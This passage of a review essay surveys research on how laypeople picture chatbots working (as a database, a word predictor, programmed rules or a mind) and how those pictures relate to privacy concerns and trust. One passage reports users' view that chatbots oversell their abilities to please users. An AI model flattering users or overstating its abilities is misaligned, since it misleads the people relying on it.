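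Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, asked 19 users to explain and draw how ChatGPT handles what they type. Eight described a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, looks for them on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. Four had only a vague idea of a message going in and a reply coming out, which one of them called "some kinds of magic". Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that produces its reply word by word. The "super searcher" description fits today's chatbots better than it fit ChatGPT in 2023.

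Children make similar comparisons. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), students most often compared ChatGPT to a search engine or to "an advanced Alexa". They inferred that it could not know about research that wasn't yet online, and that it should be good at facts and calculation because it was a computer. The first inference is sound for a model that cannot search. The second is the trust one would expect from the database belief, and it is riskier because chatbots hallucinate.

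The other lay pictures are harder to find on their own. Programmed rules mostly appeared as part of the super searcher picture. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one participant imagined rules that matched keywords to databases, and another assumed that human staff helped produce the replies. The closest thing to an associative memory was the idea that ChatGPT stores each question as a key and, when a similar one arrives, retrieves answers that earlier users rated highly.

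Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups and sorted laypeople's folk theories about chatbots into three areas: where the chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. These theories shaped people's strategies for dealing with chatbots. Focus groups let researchers watch people build an explanation together, but a theory that the whole group voices may have come from one confident speaker.

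### Several pictures in one head

A person can give two incompatible accounts of how a chatbot works in the same conversation. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users before and after four search tasks, and asked them to think aloud during the tasks. One participant said that the system "calculates the possibility of the appearance of [the] next word" from its training data, but also that it takes the question, finds matching resources "in this database" and assembles a response.

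The first account is a general statement that the participant seems to have picked up somewhere, since it began with "I've heard". The second explains how a particular question gets its answer. Degachi and colleagues found in many of their interviews that people could describe the overall system correctly and still not use that knowledge to explain a single search. Eleven of the 16 participants were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce a reply.

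Degachi and colleagues count mixing the pictures as an error, which is a little harsh. The four chatbots in their study all fetched web pages and passed them to the model, so "finds resources, then assembles a response" was a fair account of those products. The confusion is more striking because the researchers recruited from their own network. Of the 14 people who gave their details, all had at least a master's degree and six worked in or studied computer science. People with less technical knowledge may be at least as likely to mix the pictures.

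This is a practical problem for survey researchers. When asked how ChatGPT works in general, a person may say that it predicts words, but think of it as a database when deciding whether to trust its answer about mushrooms, which was one of the four tasks.

People also switch pictures when they switch products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 Americans aged 18 to 62, including a construction worker, a writer and several people in IT. Each participant started to book a New York hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia through an add-on. The order was random and the personal details were fake. Participants then drew where their information had gone. Wang and colleagues found four models in the drawings:

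| Model of the chatbot | What people thought happened | Does trust in the company carry over to the chatbot? | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot makes the booking and exchanges data with its parent company | No | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window, and the company behind it makes the booking | Yes, though the two are separate | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and the company are the same thing | Yes, and so does distrust | 4 | 0 |
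| Agent | The chatbot passes the details straight to the booking service | The company is not in the picture | 9 | 21 |

"Agent" here means a go-between and is unrelated to the agency that people see in a mind. Twelve of the 21 interviewees changed mental models between the two chatbots, during an interview of about an hour.

These pictures are about the product around the network, meaning who receives the data and who acts on it, rather than how the network writes its replies. Someone could therefore understand word prediction fully and still be wrong about where a credit card number goes.

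### From pictures to privacy decisions

Wang and colleagues connect people's mental models to trust. One woman who saw Gemini as a window onto Google worried that a leak of her card details could do her great damage, but felt safe sharing them because she trusted Google. Two people who saw Gemini and Google as one thing reached opposite conclusions. One was not very worried about entering payment details because she already knew Google, while the other refused to because of Google's record on privacy. All three linked Gemini to Google, so their opinion of Google shaped how willing they were to share their details.

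Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted ChatGPT more and worried about it less because their picture of it was simpler and more consistent. The finding surprised them because earlier privacy research had found that people usually worry less when one company provides the whole service.

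The results for individual participants make this explanation doubtful. Nine people held the agent model for both chatbots, but eight of them were concerned about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, so something else must explain at least part of the difference. It could be Google's reputation, since in Gemini's case even the "go-between" passed the data to a Google service. It could also be the task, since ChatGPT ended by giving people a link to Expedia, while Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself. Among the 12 people who did change models, concern fell further, from all 12 to two, so the model may matter as well, but the groups are too small to settle it. Nobody's real data was at stake, so the study recorded what people said about privacy and not what they would do.

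Zhang and colleagues found a more direct link between what people believed about training and what they worried about. Eight of their 19 participants thought ChatGPT used their messages only to judge whether its replies had been good. Ten thought the messages themselves became training data. A model can memorize training text and later reproduce it for a stranger, but people in the first group found this hard to imagine. One could not see how the zip code in her message could affect a later reply. In the second group, one man pasted in only a few sentences of an unpublished paper at a time, in case ChatGPT remembered all of it. A woman in the same group who wrote short stories hesitated to ask it for comments on them.

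The interviewers then explained memorization to the 16 participants who had not brought it up themselves. Most stayed unconcerned. Four were surprised and more worried about what they had disclosed, and three of those said they might change what they share. Many of the others said they had never typed in anything sensitive. This was a crude test with no comparison group, and the interviewer's presence should, if anything, have encouraged people to sound worried. The result suggests that correcting people's beliefs about how AI works changes their judgment mainly when they see something of their own at risk.

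### "Knows" and "thinks"

In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, many interviewees talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". Some used these words as shorthand, as when people say that a car "doesn't want to start". For others, the words contributed to a misunderstanding. People who cite an article have usually read it, so these interviewees assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer must match them. Most interviewees treated links as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

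The opposite picture, of a chatbot as a library rather than a reader, can create the same false confidence and also lead people not to click the link. An interviewee in India called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored, and several others there saw them as neutral collectors of sources.

CNTI's own standard of accuracy is questionable. CNTI says chatbots produce answers from patterns and algorithms rather than by reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the two-step Dallas trace. The mistake that matters for risk is the narrower assumption that a cited page supports the sentence next to it.

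Whether comparing a chatbot to a person raises trust depends on the kind of person. In the study by Degachi and colleagues, six of the 16 participants compared chatbots to an entry-level assistant, an expert, a coworker or a salesman. The one who thought of an entry-level assistant said this was why they had to double-check everything. Some participants said chatbots oversell their abilities because they intend to please the user. It is doubtful that chatbots have this intention, but the description is quite a good prediction of their behavior, since developers train them on the replies that people prefer.

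Picturing AI as human may matter most when a chatbot fails. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) studied how people react to nonsensical replies, and *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes their results. People with a background in computer science, or long experience with chatbots, took a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which led to a general fear of AI. This fits the prediction that people who see a mind in AI will see a harmful answer as a choice. But the two groups also differ in experience and comfort with computers, and either could explain the fear.

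### Where the pictures come from

People rarely remember where they got an idea, so researchers usually infer its source from the comparisons and examples people use. Li and colleagues identify three sources: people's interpretations of terms such as "machine learning", their own use of chatbots, and comparisons of chatbots to familiar objects. Other interviews give details for each and add films and news as sources.

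**Older technology.** People usually compare chatbots to search engines and voice assistants, and they carry over their expectations of those products. One participant in the study by Degachi and colleagues explained chatbots to friends as an extreme version of the word suggestions on a phone, a comparison that leads naturally to the word-prediction belief. The search-engine comparison leads to the database belief instead. So the picture people form may depend on which older product a chatbot reminds them of.

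Some people based their picture of the AI on what they saw in the interface. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), people used a chat tool alongside ordinary search results. Several concluded that the chat was summarizing the websites next to it, though two said they had no idea where the answers came from. In the hotel study, people noticed the Expedia icon in ChatGPT and built their picture around it. Most overlooked the Google Hotels icon in Gemini because they saw it as simply part of Google.

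Designers can't count on such cues. Degachi and colleagues added lists of sources to their chatbots' replies, partly to show that the system was searching online. Participants liked the lists, but only three, who already knew more about chatbots, took them as a sign of an online search. Others had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing the answer, so they weren't sure what the lists meant.

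**Trial and error.** People draw on their own experience, and it can mislead them. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues believed that ChatGPT built a personal model for her, because its answers improved during a conversation. A better explanation is that her earlier messages were still in the text the network was processing. A participant in the study by Degachi and colleagues noticed that the quality of answers differed at night and wondered whether website traffic was the cause, although random draws make answers vary at any hour. Experience can also lead people to accurate beliefs. The man who rationed his unpublished paper had once typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant, which completed it with the classmate's school ID number.

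**Films and news.** Science fiction has less influence in these interviews than one might expect. In 2021, FrameWorks researchers heard about robots taking over, but people more readily thought of Alexa and Fitbit, a brand of fitness watch. People seem to learn from the news mostly about what companies do. Two participants in the study by Degachi and colleagues mentioned that companies may have illegally collected too much data for training. A lack of news also matters. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues found it hard to picture a chatbot leaking her data because she had never seen a report of it.

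### Pictures of AI before ChatGPT

The FrameWorks interviews are the oldest in this group, and they deal most directly with policy. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, report on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked about predictive algorithms, which use past data to estimate what will happen, in policing, child welfare and health care. They had first interviewed 11 researchers and advocates to establish what the public ought to know, including that AI can reinforce discrimination. Each "obstacle" they list is therefore a gap between the public's thinking and that message:

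1. **People are unclear about what AI is.** They used the term for impressive new gadgets, whether or not these relied on AI, and rarely thought of Google's search engine or social media feeds.
2. **They don't know how predictive algorithms work.** They said that people "fed" data into AI and that it "spits out" a result, with nothing in between. Some imagined prediction as surveillance or fortune-telling. One suggested implanting chips in children at risk of abuse, so that social workers could see what was happening to them.
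3. **They misunderstand the relationship between people and AI.** They asked whether AI would replace humans and overlooked the people who design it and use its results.
4. **They don't see how AI can sustain an unfair system.** They put harm down to "glitches", or thought the main inequality was that rich people could afford better AI.
5. **They think regulation is for stopping "bad actors".** They saw the technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning, so harm had to come from someone who misused it.

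The third obstacle also involves a shifting picture, this time of intelligence. When interviewees thought of intelligence as storing and retrieving information, they saw AI as superior to people and welcomed it for medical diagnosis and detective work. When they thought of intelligence as creativity and feeling, they rejected the idea of AI looking after children or the sick. A survey question on whether AI is "intelligent" would mix these two meanings, although they lead to opposite judgments.

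The fourth and fifth obstacles show people reasoning from a cause to a remedy, as the mental-models approach expects. Interviewees who blamed misuse wanted experts to train users, companies to police their own products and governments to watch for unethical use. If a tool is neutral and its makers mean well, there is little reason to regulate how they build it. The idea of a glitch also fits a belief in programmed rules, since someone who holds that belief would expect bugs. But the interviews cannot rule out the possibility that people who already liked technology chose explanations that excused it.

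Interviewees gave more weight to government oversight once they recognized, during the conversation, that AI could harm people. They did not need a better understanding of how an algorithm works to recognize this. Spending two hours discussing the social effects of AI with an interviewer may well prompt such a change, so an experiment is still needed to test the effect on policy support.

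## Surveys that ask people how AI works

Only a survey of a large, representative sample can show how many people hold each of these pictures. In the most direct survey, from August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the research firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots and weighted the answers to match the adult population. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The institute's analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but it also released the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra used that dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to examine the answers to the questions about how chatbots work.

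Most respondents knew what chatbots are for: 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how they do it.

| Question | Answer | Share | Nearest lay picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI do when someone asks it a question? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Database belief |
| | Guesses which words come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Word-prediction belief |
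| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Programmed-rules belief |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | None |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Fits several |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% | Programmed-rules belief |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Database belief |

By this measure, the database belief is the most common belief about chatbots among Americans, 17 points ahead of the word-prediction belief. The share who believe in programmed rules depends on the question. A third of respondents thought that programmers wrote the rules, but only a fifth thought that the finished chatbot follows a script. So at least 12% believed in hand-written rules but chose another description, such as the database, for what happens when someone asks a question.

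A person can choose the correct answer about learning without understanding training. For example, they can think that a chatbot read millions of books and articles, stored them and now looks up what it needs. At least 11% of respondents combined "read huge amounts of text" with a wrong answer about how the chatbot replies. The 23% who said that people typed in answers were partly right, since developers train chatbots on example replies, some of which people write.

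Frequent users more often knew how chatbots learn to write, but they did no better on the question about replies. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. If "regular users" means the 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes, there were about 690 of them, with a margin of error of five or six points, so the survey could have missed a small advantage. On the question about learning, the youngest adults and college graduates were more often right, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules, perhaps because the software they grew up with worked that way.

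Searchlight also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Of the respondents, 51% knew that it means making things up, 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but the question partly tests vocabulary. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the word for it. People can also know the word and still misunderstand how chatbots work, since at least 23% of respondents answered this question correctly but were wrong about how chatbots reply. Mishra suspects that the database belief makes people trust chatbots too much. If so, the effect should be weaker among people who hold that belief but have learned that chatbots invent things.

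### The limits of a forced choice

The shares for the four answers about how a chatbot replies add up to 100%, so people who didn't know had to pick one and were counted as believing it. The share who picked the correct answer, 28%, is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The wrong answers suggest that people were not guessing blindly. If people with no idea had chosen evenly among the four options, guesses could account for no more than 6% of respondents on each option, because only 6% chose the least popular one, the human writer. At most 24% of respondents can then have been guessing, and at least 39% chose the database for some reason. But sensible guessers would rule out the human writer and choose among the other three. Up to 21% of respondents could then have chosen each of these by luck, and the shares who really held each belief could be as low as 24% for the database and 7%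 for word prediction. Even these limits assume that guesses spread evenly, and they probably don't, because most people expect a computer to look things up.

Respondents also had to choose one answer, although many people hold several beliefs about how AI works. Degachi and colleagues' interviewee who described both next-word probabilities and a database could have chosen either, depending on which came to mind first. The options also left out two beliefs. Someone who thinks a question calls up related things the AI has learned would have had to choose between the database and the "patterns it learned", so the survey can't be used to estimate how common this associative-memory belief is. No option matched the belief that the AI understands the question and reasons its way to an answer.

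### When "it looks it up" is right

The correct answer has also become less clear, because many chatbots now search the web. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Microsoft Copilot users, describes their belief that it relies on search results as "surprisingly close" to how the product works. But participants meant different things by this. One thought Copilot used something like the top five Google results, another thought it repeated whatever appeared most often in its sources, and a third thought it learned from other users which answers were popular. All three might choose "looking up the exact answer in a database" on a questionnaire.

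Interviewees in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often assumed that chatbots rephrase web pages or search databases. The researchers treat this as a mistake, although they accept that some chatbots do search. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, distinguishes the model from the search more clearly. One of its cards explains that the search happens outside the model and may find a different answer from the one the model would predict.

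Many people now encounter AI when they search for information. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 people in the United States, the most common use of AI was looking up the answer to a question, at 60%. People who use AI this way could easily conclude that it works by looking up answers.

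Some of Searchlight's 45% were therefore describing a product they had used, so the share who misunderstand the model is probably lower, though by an unknown amount. The option mentioned an exact answer in a database, which is a poor description of a web search too, so it isn't clear how many people chose it with a search in mind.

A better survey question would rule out search from the start. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to explain the insides of neural networks to nonexperts, has a quiz question about a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" but answers a question correctly. The correct choice is that the model generated the answer from patterns in its training, without looking anything up. The wrong choices include that it found the answer in an internal database, or that it matched the question to a stored one with a saved answer.

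Even the *PatchLens* quiz marks as wrong an answer that may be right, which is that the model reached its conclusion by applying facts and rules it memorized during training. In the Dallas example, Claude combined a learned link between Dallas and Texas with a learned link between Texas and Austin. A person who had read about that experiment might reasonably choose this answer. The more precisely researchers describe each mechanism, the more their answer key depends on unsettled questions about how networks work.

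### Surveys that let people be unsure

The best data from outside the United States come from Germany. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed 1,028 adults in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a new sample of 1,013 in mid-2023. They set quotas for age, gender and education so that each sample resembled the German population. Respondents rated how likely each account of how AI writes was, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "for certain", rather than choosing one.

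No explanation of how the AI works stood out. Many people answered "perhaps" to every item, and few were certain of anything. In 2023 the researchers added the statement that the AI calculates which word is most likely to come next, and people found it about as plausible as most of the others. Among the statements about where the AI gets its content, the most popular was that it was trained on certain content and then draws on it. This is the nearest any of these surveys comes to an associative-memory option, although someone who thinks the AI uses a database could also agree with it.

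The German results suggest that the Searchlight figures are too definite. If Americans are as uncertain as Germans were, many of the 45% who chose the database only weakly prefer that answer and would easily give it up. But the two surveys differ in subject as well as format. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle asked about AI-written texts in general, which include automated weather and sports reports. Older programs of that kind do follow rules that people wrote, so a German who thought several accounts were likely could have been right. Rating scales also have a weakness, since "perhaps" is an easy answer for someone who wants to finish a questionnaire.

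The 2023 respondents also judged 15 statements as true or false, with a "don't know" option. About 12% got none right, and a large share chose "don't know" for each statement. Almost half thought that the quality of AI-written text depends only on the training data.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Calice, Bao and colleagues, gives a baseline from before ChatGPT for the belief that AI follows rules written by programmers. The survey covered 2,700 American adults in February and March 2020. About 36% thought it was true that programmers of AI know exactly how their algorithms adapt to new information, 39% thought it was false and 25% didn't know. Only 9% were sure it was true and 12% sure it was false. The 36% is close to the 33% in Searchlight's survey five years later, but the items measure different things, because a person can believe that programmers understand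 a system without believing that they wrote its rules. The 2020 survey also showed respondents a definition of AI as able to act "without explicit human instructions", which may have steered some people away from the belief in programmed rules.

### What a longer quiz can add

Researchers can use a quiz with many questions to account for guessing and see which wrong answers go together. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) gave 568 US undergraduates 14 multiple-choice questions on how chatbots work, what their weaknesses are and how they affect society. The students came from two classes at one large university and from an online panel, and 44% studied computer science, so the results don't represent undergraduates in general.

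To score the quiz, the researchers used a standard model from educational testing. It gives the probability that a student answers a question correctly as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance that a student who knows almost nothing picks the right answer. If c is 0.25 and a is 1, a student whose ability matches the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of being right, and one three units below it still has about a 29% chance. One answer is therefore weak evidence of a student's ability, but getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong suggests lucky guessing. On most measures, this model fitted the students' answers better than two simpler ones that ignored guessing.

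Rismanchian and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort students into groups with similar answers. One group, with 28% of the students, mixed the database belief with the human-like-mind belief. These students said that chatbots search their data to answer questions and search a database to find code. But they explained a chatbot's multiplication errors by saying that it works step by step and makes mistakes, like a person. They also had the highest expectations of chatbots. A quiz with only one question on mechanism could miss this mixture. The number of groups was partly the researchers' decision, since one method suggested eight and they settled on three.

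The students also rated how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks, and the researchers compared the ratings with tests of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot from March 2024. On average, students overestimated the chatbots on about a third of the tasks and underestimated them on fewer. For example, 84% thought a chatbot was very likely to find five words that each contain two a's, but the chatbots tended to offer words such as "banana", which has three. Students who knew more overestimated the chatbots on fewer tasks, with the share about 6 percentage points lower for each additional unit of ability, or roughly one standard deviation. Frequent users scored higher on the quiz, as they did on Searchlight's question about learning, but they overestimated the chatbots slightly more than other students with the same score. These are all correlations, and students who are careful by temperament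 might both learn more and expect less.

The answer key for such a quiz goes out of date quickly. In the spring of 2024, 44% of ChatGPT-3.5 users thought it was very likely to name the winner of that year's Super Bowl. They overestimated the model, which had no internet access and whose training data ended in 2023. The same answer about a chatbot with web search would be correct today. The explanation that chatbots multiply step by step and make mistakes along the way has also become partly true, now that reasoning models write out intermediate steps. Researchers who reuse an old quiz may therefore mark people as ignorant when their answers reflect experience with newer chatbots.

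### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Most attitude polls ask about "AI" rather than a specific product such as a chatbot, and people interpret the term differently. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues at Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, and another 6% named generative AI or LLMs. Others named robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator* (8%), image or video tools (7%), the internet or technology in general (4%), or search engines (3%). Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology.

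So only about a third thought first of the kind of system Searchlight asked about. Familiarity with the term doesn't solve this problem. The share of adults who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, but half still do not use chatbots, and what people have heard may be about robots or faked videos.

Studies that link beliefs about AI to attitudes can mislead when their questions bring different systems to mind. A researcher might ask people how a chatbot works and then how much "AI" worries them. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database and of AI as a killer robot could describe a harmless system in the first answer and report fear in the second. Such answers would make the link between beliefs and worry look weaker than it is. Polls on regulating AI have the same weakness when they don't say which systems the rules would cover.

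In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to find out what people had in mind when they answered a poll about AI. It started from two 2025 polls that seem to contradict each other. In an Ipsos poll, 42% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweigh the costs and 41% said the reverse, while in a Pew survey 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults whose makeup matched the census, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of when they answered.

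Most respondents had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but others had thought of voice assistants, fitness trackers, search algorithms or medical tools. The larger difference was whether they considered only effects on individuals or also effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Of the 64% who considered only individuals, 62% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

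Second Raven goes too far in claiming that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interview came after the poll question, so people may have picked considerations to justify the answer they had just given. Someone who dislikes AI has more reason to bring up job losses than someone who enjoys using it. What people were thinking about also doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the polls. Second Raven asked the same question as Ipsos, but only 20% of its respondents disagreed, half the share in the Ipsos poll, and Pew asked about feelings instead of benefits. Still, the finding is a warning for studies of lay beliefs, because two people with the same beliefs about how a chatbot works can reach opposite judgments of AI if one is thinking about email and the other about jobs.

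### How many people see a mind in AI

Estimates of how many people believe AI has a human-like mind vary even more than estimates for beliefs about its mechanisms, mainly because researchers differ in what they count as believing it. The best-known figure comes from Colombatto and Fleming (2024), *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds of the 300 US adults surveyed thought that AI tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to see consciousness in it.

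The two-thirds who saw "some degree" of consciousness in ChatGPT are all the respondents who rated it above 1 on a scale from 1 (it clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 US adults about a year later, and 43% chose the lowest point, compared with 33% in the earlier survey. A majority (57%) still saw some possibility of consciousness, but the median rating was 6, so it would be misleading to say that most Americans believe ChatGPT is conscious. The average was higher, at 21.5, because a minority gave high ratings.

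The drop between the two surveys does not necessarily mean that people have become more skeptical. Participants in the second survey also took a quiz with advice they were told came from ChatGPT. Those who took the quiz before rating gave slightly higher ratings than those who took it afterwards, so the setting may have affected the results. Lin also cites nationally representative research on the metaphors people use for AI, showing that perceived human-likeness rose over time.

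Respondents saw far more intelligence than feeling in ChatGPT. Colombatto and colleagues also asked about 20 mental abilities, again on a scale of 1 to 100. Abilities linked to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, averaged 59, while those linked to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt, averaged 12. The two groups correspond roughly to the agency and experience that Gray and colleagues found in studying mind perception. The belief that AI has a human-like mind combines both, and a question about "a mind" doesn't reveal which one people are agreeing with.

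*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. It defines subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI system already had it, and the median researcher gave 1%. For 2034 the medians were 30% and 25%, and for 2100 they were 60% and 70%. The public's estimates are not far from the experts', though the public is slightly more doubtful over the long run. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among researchers.

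People who use LLMs see more of a mind in them when the question is about behavior. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 US LLM users, commissioned by Elon University. Asked whether the model they use most "acts like it" understands them, 40% said it does at least some of the time, and 70% said it does at least a small amount of the time. The figures were 39% and 69% for thinking and reasoning, and 25% and 43% for making moral judgments.

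These figures probably overstate how many users believe that a model has a mind, because a person can say that a model acts as if it understands without believing that it does. Only 11% said their model ever seems to express sadness, and 7% said it seems to respond jealously. But 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, and 40% thought it likely that LLMs will develop their own identity and goals within a decade. Only half the sample answered the last question, so its margin of error is 7.5 points, but it comes closest to measuring the belief that should make loss of control easy to imagine.

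Among users who regularly have spoken conversations with a model, 82% said that it acts as if it understands them at least a little, compared with 53% of users who never have such conversations. Talking aloud may make a model seem more like a person, or people who already see it that way may prefer to talk to it. The question in the German survey was about language instead of behavior, and almost half of respondents thought that language models have learned to understand language as a human does, about as many as overrated the training data.

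AI's abilities may lead some people to believe that it has subjective experience. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. As AI systems take on such work, people who hold this view will have to decide whether the systems have subjective experience or whether the work never required it.

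## Correlations between beliefs about AI and trust

To find out whether beliefs about AI matter for trust, researchers need to know more than how many people hold each belief. They first have to measure beliefs and trust in the same people and check whether the two vary together.

Trust in chatbots is fairly high. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70% trusted LLMs at least somewhat to be accurate on each of five topics, including health, elections and legal matters, but only 38% did on personal relationships. The national figures are probably lower, because 93% of this online sample had used an LLM, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 1,000 Americans, people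 who had never used an LLM trusted them less. Neither paper reports how people's beliefs about how AI works relate to their trust.

### Thousands of metaphors for AI

The largest such study is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked participants for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and told them that accuracy didn't matter. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and gave a reason. They then rated three statements on a five-point scale: that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe to use. Their trust score was the average of the three ratings. The researchers discarded 276 metaphors that closely resembled ones they had generated with ChatGPT, leaving 11,790.

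Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share of American adults who do. In nearly every month, fewer than 3% were 65 or older.

To sort the metaphors, software turned each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program then put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers read the groups and merged those that expressed the same idea, which left 20 types. For example, a chef combining ingredients and a machine stringing ideas together both became "synthesizer". Finally, they added each remaining metaphor to the nearest type if it was close enough. After this, about 90% of the metaphors had a type.

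The most common types were a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). The rarest was a thief (0.5%, or 57 people).

Although the question was about how AI works, some of the metaphors describe a mechanism and others a mind. "Search engine" and "library", together 14% of the metaphors, are nearest to the database belief. The "mirror" type (4%) contains the clearest versions of the word-prediction belief, including a mimic that has learned which words go together. One participant described something close to an associative memory, in which data is "tied to key words" and the right word retrieves it. "Friend" and "teacher" are closer to a human-like mind. But a metaphor is weaker evidence of belief than an answer to a direct question, because someone who compares AI to a library may not think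 it literally works like one.

### How a sentence gets a score

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth (friendly, kind) and competence (capable, intelligent). Psychologists use warmth and competence to describe how people judge strangers.

For human-likeness, they used a language model that fills in missing words. Take "AI is a teacher", their own example. They remove "AI" and compare how likely the model finds "he" or "she" in the gap with how likely it finds "it":

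A = ln[(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

In an invented example, the model gives "he" 30%, "she" 20% and "it" 2% for "AI is a teacher", so A = ln(50/2) ≈ 3.2. For "AI is a library", it gives "he" and "she" 0.5% each and "it" 40%, so A = ln(1/40) ≈ −3.7. The researchers counted a metaphor as human-like if A was above zero, so the teacher metaphor counts and the library metaphor does not.

For warmth, they took a published list of words that people rate as warm or cold, averaged the number lists of the warm words, and subtracted the average for the cold ones. This gives a direction that points from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score, which can range from −1 to 1, is the cosine of the angle between its own number list and that direction. For example, suppose each list had two numbers instead of 768, and the warm words averaged (0.8, 0.3) and the cold ones (0.2, 0.3). The direction would be (0.6,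 0). If the list for "AI is a teacher" were (0.3, 0.4), its warmth would be (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6. They scored competence the same way with a different word list.

The method makes odd mistakes on single sentences. It scored "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. It also scored a metaphor about a computer that predicts the next word without understanding as warm, though incompetent. Averages over hundreds of sentences are more reliable, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction. The human-likeness score also measures wording rather than belief, so a person who calls AI a maid may not think that it feels anything.

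### What changed in 16 months

During the study, while chatbots were spreading, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, but average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

The percentages are relative changes, and the warmth score has an arbitrary zero point, so "41% warmer" does not mean that people felt 41% more warmth. Cheng and colleagues also questioned different people each month. The share of white participants fell from 74% in the first monthly sample to 56% in February 2024, while the share of women rose from 49% to 57%. Women and people of color gave more human-like metaphors throughout, so part of the rise may come from these changes in the sample.

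### How much of trust the metaphors explain

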